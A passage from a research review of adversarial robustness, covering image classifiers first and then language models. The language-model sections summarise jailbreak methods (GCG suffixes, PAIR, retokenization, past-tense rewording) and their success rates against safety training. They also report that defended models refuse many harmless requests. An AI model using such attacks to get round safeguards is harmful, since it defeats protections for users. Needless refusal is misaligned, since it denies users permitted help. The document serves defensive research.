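| Network | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, PGD-trained teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of first 500 |
| De Palma, student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
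| Melis and colleagues, student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The student that Melis and colleagues trained has the highest certified accuracy they report for a ReLU network at this budget. Its gain over earlier methods is small, since plain interval training reached 35.28%. Networks with a Lipschitz limit do better, and extra training data improves them further. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78% after adding generated images to the training set, which is still higher than the 2026 ReLU results.

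These guarantees come with a large drop in accuracy. De Palma's student network is 23 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on unmodified images, and almost 5 points less accurate even under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained networks, which are much larger, reach about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is far above any of these certified figures, but nobody has proved how much of it would remain under a better attack.

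The students give some indirect evidence of how thorough AutoAttack is. Their true robust accuracy is within 1.3 points of what AutoAttack measured, so the attacks missed very little on these two networks. The same may not hold for PGD-trained networks, because training that makes a network easy to verify may also make it easier to attack thoroughly.

### What an average leaves out

If a network has 75% robust accuracy, that guarantees nothing about a particular photograph, because the photograph may be among the 25% on which the network fails, and the figure doesn't show which images those are. Certified accuracy is also an average, but each image it counts has its own proof, so a user can look up whether a given test image is covered.

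Each new image needs its own proof, so certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often the verifier would succeed on other images. De Palma followed common practice in the field and tuned settings directly on the evaluation images. Each certificate remains valid after such tuning, but the estimate may be slightly high.

Robust accuracy is an average, so it also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose which image to perturb. At 75% robust accuracy, ten randomly chosen images have a 94% chance of including at least one that the network gets wrong, either before or after a perturbation. An attacker with the weights can find that image on a private copy of the network and submit only that one. This works when the attacker can use any image of a given kind, such as any photograph of a stop sign. But an attacker who has to alter one specific image, such as a document that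 someone else supplied, may find that it is robust.

Jung and Szyller similarly criticize standard evaluations. They argue that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack, so they designed an audit to find weak cases.

### The canary audit

The audit plants wrong labels in the training data and tests how firmly the network holds to them. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

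1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each training image, estimate how far an attack could reduce the gap m between the correct logit and the runner-up. The estimate is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, which would be exact for a linear model.
2. Take the 1% of training images with the lowest estimates, 500 in all, and change each label to the runner-up class. These images are the canaries.
3. Train a new network on the altered data with Mądry's method.
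4. Select the canaries to which the new network gives the planted label. Run 20 steps of targeted PGD at 8/255 to make it return the true label.

The network learned the planted label for 337 of the canaries (67.40%). PGD restored the true label on 307 of those (91.10%), and half the budget was enough for 206 of them. Ordinary PGD attacks on the same network succeeded on 36.82% of the test images it had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation can miss systematic failures.

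The 91% and 37% figures measure different things. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a successful recovery does the reverse, so the perturbed canary isn't an adversarial example. It does show that the prediction was unstable within the ball, which a certificate would rule out. It is unsurprising that a planted exception is easy to undo, because the canary still looks like its true class and the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled images of that class.

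High recovery isn't clearly a fault either. If PGD could never recover a canary, the network would have memorised the wrong answers so firmly that no permitted change could correct them. The audit's results for other training methods support this doubt. With 1% canaries, PGD recovered 64.29% of the learned canaries under TRADES and 91.10% under Mądry's method. TRADES therefore looks much better in the audit, but its robust accuracy on test images was slightly lower, at 49.79% compared with 51.31%.

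The canaries were also chosen to be near the decision boundary, which should make their predictions easier to change whatever their labels. This seems to explain only a little of the result. When Jung and Szyller chose the images at random and gave them the runner-up label, the network learned 67 of 500, and PGD recovered 57 of those (85%). The few random images that the network learned to mislabel may already have been ambiguous, so selection could still play some part.

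A more direct test would be to attack the same near-boundary images in a network trained on their correct labels. If PGD broke about 90% of them, the audit would have found a group of images on which the network is weak. If it broke closer to 37%, the planted labels would be the main cause. Jung and Szyller compare the canaries with ordinary images, which doesn't separate these explanations. Their evidence supports looking for weak cases, but it doesn't show that Mądry's method is 91% vulnerable on any natural group of images.

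The audit also covered two certified defences, randomised smoothing and a method that combines interval and linear bounds. PGD recovered some canaries on both, but never inside a certified radius, so the certificates held. With 1% canaries, the mean certified radius under smoothing was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. Under the bound-based method it was 0.0459 for ordinary images and 0.0090 for canaries, and about 4.6% of the audited canaries had a radius of zero. An auditor could therefore identify the weak predictions by their small radii, without running an attack.

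## Perturbations outside the norm ball and images that change class

A certificate or robust-accuracy figure applies to one norm ball. White-box access helps an attacker search that ball but doesn't enlarge it. Real attackers may be able to make changes outside the ball, often without using gradients. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a limit on what the defender knows, and distinguishes the changes that can occur in use from those the defender can train against. Even training on ℓ2 changes up to 0.50 and then meeting one of 0.51 counts as a mismatch.

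### Budgets above the training budget

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their networks with PGD at budgets other than the training values of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was equal or higher at smaller budgets. At larger budgets, it declined smoothly on CIFAR-10 but dropped sharply on MNIST just above 0.3. No network can stay accurate on either dataset at budgets above 0.5, because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

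The pixel thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer are the likely cause of that drop. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate formulas for the three filters in one of Mądry's networks, where x is a single pixel value and any negative result becomes zero:

- 0.60 × (x − 0.3)
- 1.34 × (x − 0.3)
- 0.86 × (x − 0.7)

Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (background) or 1 (part of the digit). With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel only to 0.3, where all three filters still output zero, but with a budget of 0.4 the attacker can raise it to 0.4, where the second filter outputs 0.134. The attacker can do this to every background pixel at once. Photographs contain colour values across the whole range, so fixed thresholds would protect them less well. This may be why the decline on CIFAR-10 is gradual.

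The network learned these thresholds through adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

### Why PGD overstated ℓ2 robustness

The thresholds also made the MNIST network look robust to ℓ2 attacks. PGD failed to find ℓ2 adversarial examples even with a budget of 4.5, which is enough to change which digit a person sees. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the network was unlikely to be that robust. A decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted class, confirmed that it was much less robust.

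Tramèr and Boneh measured the difference on 1,000 digits with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The Boundary Attack in the table is decision-based. The last column counts a digit as robust only if every ℓ2 attack they tried failed.

| MNIST network | PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

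When evaluated with PGD alone, the ℓ∞-trained network appears more robust to ℓ2 attacks than a network trained on them, but its real accuracy under ℓ2 attacks is about 60 points lower.

An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows an attacker to turn four background pixels fully white, or to raise 16 of them to 0.5. Either change crosses the 0.3 threshold and switches filters on. But those filters have a derivative of zero at a background pixel's starting value of 0, and the loss stays flat until the pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels are worth raising. The Boundary Attack doesn't need a gradient. This is gradient masking, but it mainly affects attacks that can push a pixel past the threshold. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was 91.1% against PGD and 98.5% against a decision-based attack.

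Mądry and colleagues say their MNIST network is still more robust to ℓ2 attacks than an undefended one. In Tramèr and Boneh's test on 1,000 digits, the advantage is 2.8 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

### How much robustness carries over

Robustness carries over between norms much more strongly on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, which limits the sum of all the changes. An undefended network had 0% accuracy under both attacks. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 66.2% under ℓ1 and 53.4% under ℓ∞, so ℓ1 training also provided most of the benefit of ℓ∞ training.

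Small rotations and shifts are a harder test, because they barely change how an image looks but can change individual pixels a lot. Moving a digit by one pixel can change a value at its edge from 0 to 1, more than three times the training budget. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They compared three attacks: the worst of ten random transformations, 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts, and a search through a grid of 775 combinations.

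| Network | Unmodified images | Worst of ten | PGD | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.31% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 92.62% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21% | 19.38% | 33.24% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 it helped slightly, but accuracy against them was still only 6%. An attacker doesn't need the weights to find rotations and shifts that work. On all four networks, trying ten at random lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did, because the loss has many low peaks and flat regions as the angle and shifts vary, and PGD gets stuck on them.

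Defenders can prepare for these changes if they anticipate them. Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which raised accuracy under the grid search to 97% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. Training on a wider range of transformations and taking a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each input raised these figures to 98% and 82%.

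### Training on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several kinds of perturbation at once. For every training image, they generated one adversarial example of each kind and trained on whichever had the highest loss. On MNIST, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 91.4% accurate against them, and one trained only on rotations and shifts was 94.6% accurate against those. A single network trained on both was 83.8% accurate against an attacker who could choose either kind for each image. Networks trained to resist several kinds of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than specialised networks.

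They also proved that a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. An ℓ∞ attacker can make all the weak features lean the other way but can't reverse the strong one, while an ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature but can't change all the weak ones. An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could therefore be a +1 example after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after an ℓ1 attack, and the two are statistically identical. A classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, so its average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%. Real images needn't have this structure, and the CIFAR-10 results show that some robustness to both norms is possible.

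An MNIST network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together learned the same thresholds as before, which masked its gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks during training. Its accuracy was only 52.4% once the tests included gradient-free attacks. Training on strong PGD attacks in every relevant norm can therefore still produce a network with weaknesses that PGD doesn't find.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh used a fraction of the permitted rotation and shift together with the remaining fraction of the ℓ∞ budget. This reduced the accuracy of the networks trained on both kinds of perturbation from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

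Dai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 16 defences against nine types of attack, including colour changes and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. Defences had improved on average, but every one did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. This is a severe standard because it counts only the hardest of 180 attacks, but the average does not show the weakness at all.

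More recent work has found the same mixed pattern. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on striped patterns made with Gabor filters also helped against norm-bounded and elastic attacks, while training on JPEG-based attacks made networks less robust to other changes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still finds lower robust accuracy when the attacker can use ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

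### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers are confined to a norm ball. They found well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and couldn't find a convincing one.

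In their examples, attackers face limits other than a norm ball. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen without viewers minding. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show it anything. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

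Carlini and colleagues agree that norm balls are "highly limited" and that robustness inside one doesn't imply robustness to realistic attackers. (Goodfellow is an author of both papers.) They defend using norm balls because a ball is precise enough for researchers to define and measure progress, and because a network that fails inside one will "almost certainly" fail against more realistic attackers too.

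The second claim is true if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball and knows as much as the simulated one. The illegal streamer controls every pixel of the video, so they can use any adversarial example in the ball, and having more options outside it can't make them weaker.

But the claim can fail for an attacker who can't make every perturbation in the ball. Tramèr and Boneh's networks trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but against rotations and shifts they kept 94.6% on MNIST and about 83% on CIFAR-10. The 0% figure is the wrong one to use for an attacker who can only tilt or move the object in front of a camera. The claim can also fail when the attacker lacks the weights. PubDef has 0% accuracy under white-box PGD but 88.6% under the strongest transfer attack in its evaluation.

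"Almost certainly" is therefore too strong as a general rule. Failure inside the ball is a good reason to suspect a network, but the evaluator still has to check whether the expected attacker could make the changes that caused it. A better score inside the ball also doesn't guarantee a better score outside it. For example, ℓ∞ training on MNIST reduced accuracy under rotations and shifts from 26% to 1%.

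### Attackers who can't set the pixels

PGD on images assumes that the attacker can set every pixel value directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers often make this assumption without stating it. It holds for someone uploading an image file, but not for someone altering a physical object.

An attacker who alters a stop sign controls the paint and stickers, but the pixels also depend on the camera, lighting, distance and angle. A change of 8/255 computed for one photograph may disappear in the next, even if the attacker has the exact weights. White-box access to the classifier gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, but the attacker also needs to know how the pixels depend on the sign. They could average the gradient over many simulated views, as an attacker does against a randomised defence, but the attack's success would depend on how accurate the simulation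 is.

Physical attackers can also make changes far larger than the norm ball allows. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best-known adversarial stop signs use easily visible stickers, and that knocking the sign over works from every angle, in any light, and without machine learning. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so they question whether it is worth accepting more errors on ordinary signs to resist tiny perturbations.

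Malware raises a similar problem. A detector may convert a program into a list of features, and the gradient can show which features to change, but a working program with the changed features may not exist. The malware's author can, however, rewrite almost everything else. Some viruses already encrypt their contents and randomise the code that decrypts them. Gilmer and colleagues cite two defences that limit the attacker to changing a small number of features, and find it implausible that a malware author would accept that limit.

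### Images inside the ball that change class

A ball can also be too large. If it contains images that no longer belong to the original class, a network that gives the original label throughout the ball is wrong on those images, but the test counts its answers as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such images on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, their program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the original towards it as far as the budget permitted. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

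| ℓ∞ budget | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. Its agreement with people fell to 12% on the hand-edited images. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer on many of these images.

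Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. On the successful images at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Those rates come from few images, but networks trained with larger budgets also agreed with people less often.

A smaller ε excludes the images that have changed class, but it also excludes harmless changes that alter pixel values a lot, such as shifting the whole image by one pixel. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program with such a distance could label any image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

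Natural images have the same problem at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and work in which changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. Some researchers have nevertheless trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist changes of 32/255.

### How well people do on AutoAttack images

Bartoldson and colleagues found that even the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can change what people see in an image. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

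On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. This gives 90.46%, close to the limit their scaling law predicts for networks.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the labellers.

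The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it relies on three colleagues, a small and unrepresentative group, and on an unchecked assumption about the other 7,371 images. The people also got more than a tenth of the unmodified versions wrong, so some of their errors come from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack. However, the AutoAttack changes were optimized to fool the network, so the study doesn't show how people would do against changes designed to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on more robust networks produce images that mislead people more, so the limit may move as networks improve.

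Even so, 100% is the wrong target for this test, because a network could reach it only by classifying an image as "horse" when people see another animal in it. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so the list of invalid images would need updating for each new one.

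Invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. For the other 1,902 misclassified images, either at least one labeller confidently recognised the original class or two labellers identified it.

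## White-box access and adversarial training in language models

For images, a norm ball defines the changes an attacker may make, although it poorly matches what people see. Text has no accepted equivalent. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and computes everything else from these embeddings. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the exact gradient with respect to the embeddings, but can only submit tokens.

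### Why PGD doesn't work directly on text

Suppose each embedding had just two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). A gradient step might move "cat" to (0.9, 0.1), which isn't the embedding of any word. Replacing it with the nearest token gives "cat" again, so the text doesn't change. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found the same effect in a real model, where perturbations changed the embeddings substantially but the nearest tokens stayed the same.

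PGD works on images because it can change each pixel slightly, and the gradient predicts the effect of small changes fairly well. Tokens can't be changed slightly, only swapped for other tokens, and the gradient predicts the effect of a swap badly. Attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore use the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then run the model on each candidate. The number of possible inputs isn't the main obstacle, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, far fewer than the 10^3780 images in the norm ball around one small picture.

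### Judging meaning and harm

Counting changed words is a bad substitute for a norm ball, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the whole sentence preserves it. Most safety tests avoid this problem by not limiting how much the attacker can change the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a trigger whose meaning the attacker need not preserve, since the developer wants no harmful output for any prompt, and the defence therefore has to cover every possible prompt.

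Evaluators also have to decide whether an output is harmful. They can check an image classifier's answer against the label, but a language model might refuse, agree and then give useless instructions, or provide real help. Evaluators first searched for refusal phrases and now mostly ask another language model to judge. Schwinn and colleagues warn that such judges are often only slightly better than random guessing. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked some of their judge's decisions by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the judge counted as successful may have failed.

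Text evaluations also lack a check that is available for images. An image attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, so a failure shows that the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even unlimited text attacks often fail without considerable manual effort, so a failure could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

### Models that also take images

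None of this protects a model that accepts images as well as text. An attacker can compute gradients from the text output back to the pixels, so PGD works as it does on an image classifier.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions about photographs and perturbed only the images, using untargeted ℓ∞ PGD with 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget.

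| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in relative terms, because its accuracy fell by about 10 points at the largest budget (from 41.6% without an attack in that run) while LLaVA's fell by 36. The attack looks too weak to support this conclusion. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole photograph, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, although the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to their own setup,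 such as the prompt format.

Other attacks have done much more damage. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which targeted PGD made a version of LLaVA produce the attacker's chosen behaviour more than 80% of the time, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255. They also cite Meta's test of its own image safety filter, where PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight models that do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. On text or image problems, all eight lost at least 80% of their original accuracy under attack.

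### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every batch, which is very expensive if each attack is a search over tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings instead. If E(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, the attack and the training step are:

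- Attack: choose δ to maximise log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i.
- Training: choose θ to minimise log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ) − log p(refusal | E(x) + δ).

This is the min-max formula with a targeted attack. The training loss pushes the model away from the harmful answer and towards a fixed refusal. A model could get a low loss by refusing everything, so training also includes ordinary conversations with helpful answers. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model, and ran the attack for ten steps.

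They compared the computation required with that of R2D2, an earlier method that searches for token suffixes with GCG during training. One attack took 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570, and R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes for the whole training run. *MixAT* (2025) estimates a smaller saving in money, with a model of 7 billion weights costing $192 to train with R2D2 and $20 with embedding attacks. Pass counts exaggerate the difference because they don't reflect how many passes can run in parallel.

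Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests with three text attacks: GCG, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Average robustness improved on all five models they trained. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% for R2D2, but it still succeeded often on two of the other models. Fine-tuning one model in the same way without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from the perturbations.

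They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy for GCG, which takes more compute. The p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of one model, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so training against perturbed activations might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and only at the positions of the user's prompt. PGD searches for perturbations that make the harmful answer likely, and the model learns to refuse despite them.

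On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% after adversarial training. For an attack that supplies the opening of the model's answer, the figures were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The adversarially trained model was trained on both perturbed embeddings and perturbed activations, so these results don't show how much perturbing the activations helped.

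Other researchers have reported problems with the method. *MixAT* tested the released Llama3-8B model and found that at least one of its attacks worked on 40% of harmful requests. The figure was 67.5% for a version retrained with the published code. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that latent training needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful. Its method trains on statements about personality instead of harmful requests, and the paper reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data. In this approach, as *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes it, the attack pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing.

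He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. Working with text classifiers, they run the attack on a smaller copy of the model with some of its neurons removed. Together with a more efficient way of updating the model, this cut the computation per training step by 29.6%, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. They also found that correcting only the last token's activations doesn't work, because later layers draw on the perturbed tokens before it.

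Researchers in this work treat the budget ε as a training setting and choose the value that gives the best model. It doesn't describe any attacker, whereas an image budget of 8/255 limits how much someone may change a picture. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an ℓ2 budget of 6.0 on both embeddings and activations, and Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity and limit only the number of steps.

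### Whether the robustness carries over to text

Even perfect robustness within the embedding ball would guarantee little about robustness to text attacks. If the ball around each token is too small to contain another token's embedding, the only text inside it is the original prompt. Adding a suffix takes the prompt outside the ball because it makes the prompt longer. Any protection against adversarial text therefore has to come from the model generalising beyond its training attacks.

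Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for why training against perturbed embeddings might protect a model from suffix attacks. They prove an upper bound on the model's error under such an attack, and the bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The proof covers simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, where the "prompt" is a list of real numbers that the attacker can adjust continuously. It therefore leaves out the step from continuous embeddings to discrete tokens. Based on the theory, Fu and Wang added a training penalty for uneven singular values in the embedding matrix (roughly, how much it stretches different directions). In tests on six real language models, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

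The most informative test is by Hu and colleagues, who attacked versions of Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack produced harmful output. "Random" tries many random variations of the prompt. "Natural" uses a diffusion language model to work backwards from a harmful answer to a prompt that might plausibly have led to it. The last column counts a request if any attack worked, including asking several times.

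| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random | Natural | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding attacks | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent attacks | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Natural prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Natural prompts and embedding attacks | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Embedding training generalizes well to GCG and to random variations, neither of which appeared in training, but it barely helps against the natural prompts. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. PGD finds the worst perturbation near each training prompt, but the training set contains only a small sample of the ways people can ask for something harmful. A request in the past tense or in another language may be far from every training prompt.

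Their own method, in the last row, generates 16 natural prompts for each harmful request and runs the embedding attack on those. Both parts matter, because random variations succeeded on 88% of requests without the embedding attack, as did the natural attack without the natural prompts.

The 36% may still be optimistic, because the strongest attack in the test generates prompts by the same method that Hu and colleagues used for training, although the harmful requests came from a different collection. MixAT's results show how much a new attack can matter. MixAT paraphrases each request before perturbing the embeddings, and the version that also trains on GCG suffixes had a failure rate of 15% in its own evaluation, which counted a request as a failure if any of the attacks worked. In Hu's evaluation the rate was 77%, nearly all of it due to the natural prompts, since no other attack there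 exceeded 4%.

Training directly on tokens doesn't remove the problem either. A model normally splits a string into tokens in one standard way, but the number of valid ways grows exponentially with the string's length. An attacker who controls the split can look for one that weakens the model's refusal. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) trained a model to respond consistently across different splits, which cut the success of one such attack from 40% to 2%. The training also protected against random character noise, but only one version of it protected against adversarial suffixes.

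These defences also make models refuse harmless requests. *MixAT* measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. The original Llama3-8B complied with 98.0% of them, the version trained on embedding attacks with 48.4%, and MixAT's version with 40.0%. MMLU scores fell by less than three points, so an evaluator who used only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an R2D2 model refused even "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also short commands.

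### Who can compute the gradients

Anyone running an open-weight model can compute its gradients and feed it perturbed embeddings directly, so embedding attacks on these models are realistic. An attacker running the model can also change its weights, which adversarial training on inputs isn't designed to resist.

For a closed model, only the developer and any testers it gives access to can compute gradients. According to Schwinn and colleagues, outside researchers also usually can't make the model give the same answer twice, don't know what filters surround it, and may find that the version they tested is no longer available. In 2023, researchers showed that suffixes computed on open models also worked on closed ones. Some of the closed models later resisted those suffixes, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers made the models more robust or just added a filter.

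Schwinn and colleagues suggest that academics should work mainly on open models, and that companies should offer research access to fixed versions of closed ones. Fixed versions would make black-box results repeatable, but they wouldn't give researchers gradients.

### The dispute over measurable objectives

Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on language models risks repeating the history of image defences, most of which failed under better attacks. They blame evaluations that measure too many things at once. A typical test combines many kinds of harmful request, optimises a proxy such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing, and then uses another model to judge the result. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure even if developers never trained the model to avoid it.

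Small differences in procedure can have large effects on benchmark scores. *MixAT* reports that the original Llama3-8B complied with 98% of XSTest's requests, while Hu and colleagues give the same model a score of 66% on that benchmark. A reader comparing defences across the two papers could easily mistake this gap for an effect of training.

Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower tests on open models, with shared code and public leaderboards. One test would measure whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which software can detect without a judge. Another would train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The evaluator would then know that a successful input exists, so any failure to find one would be due to the attack. This would restore a check that text evaluations lost because even unlimited attacks on text are not guaranteed to work.

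They also give arguments against their own position. Real systems combine a model with input filters, output filters and monitoring of users, and a test of the model alone leaves these out. Output filters matter especially because software can check an answer and block it, a defence that had no counterpart in image classification. Faster progress in AI could make results on small open models obsolete. People also found by hand that they could get past a model's training by rewording a request in the past tense or more politely, which automated attacks had missed.

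Hu's results support that last objection. A narrow benchmark would measure attacks like GCG well, and under GCG the model trained on embedding attacks alone failed on 4% of requests, slightly fewer than the 8% for the model also trained on natural prompts. Across all the attacks, however, the first model failed on 88% of requests and the second on 36%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrow tests as a complement to broad ones, and a developer choosing between these two models would need the broad test.
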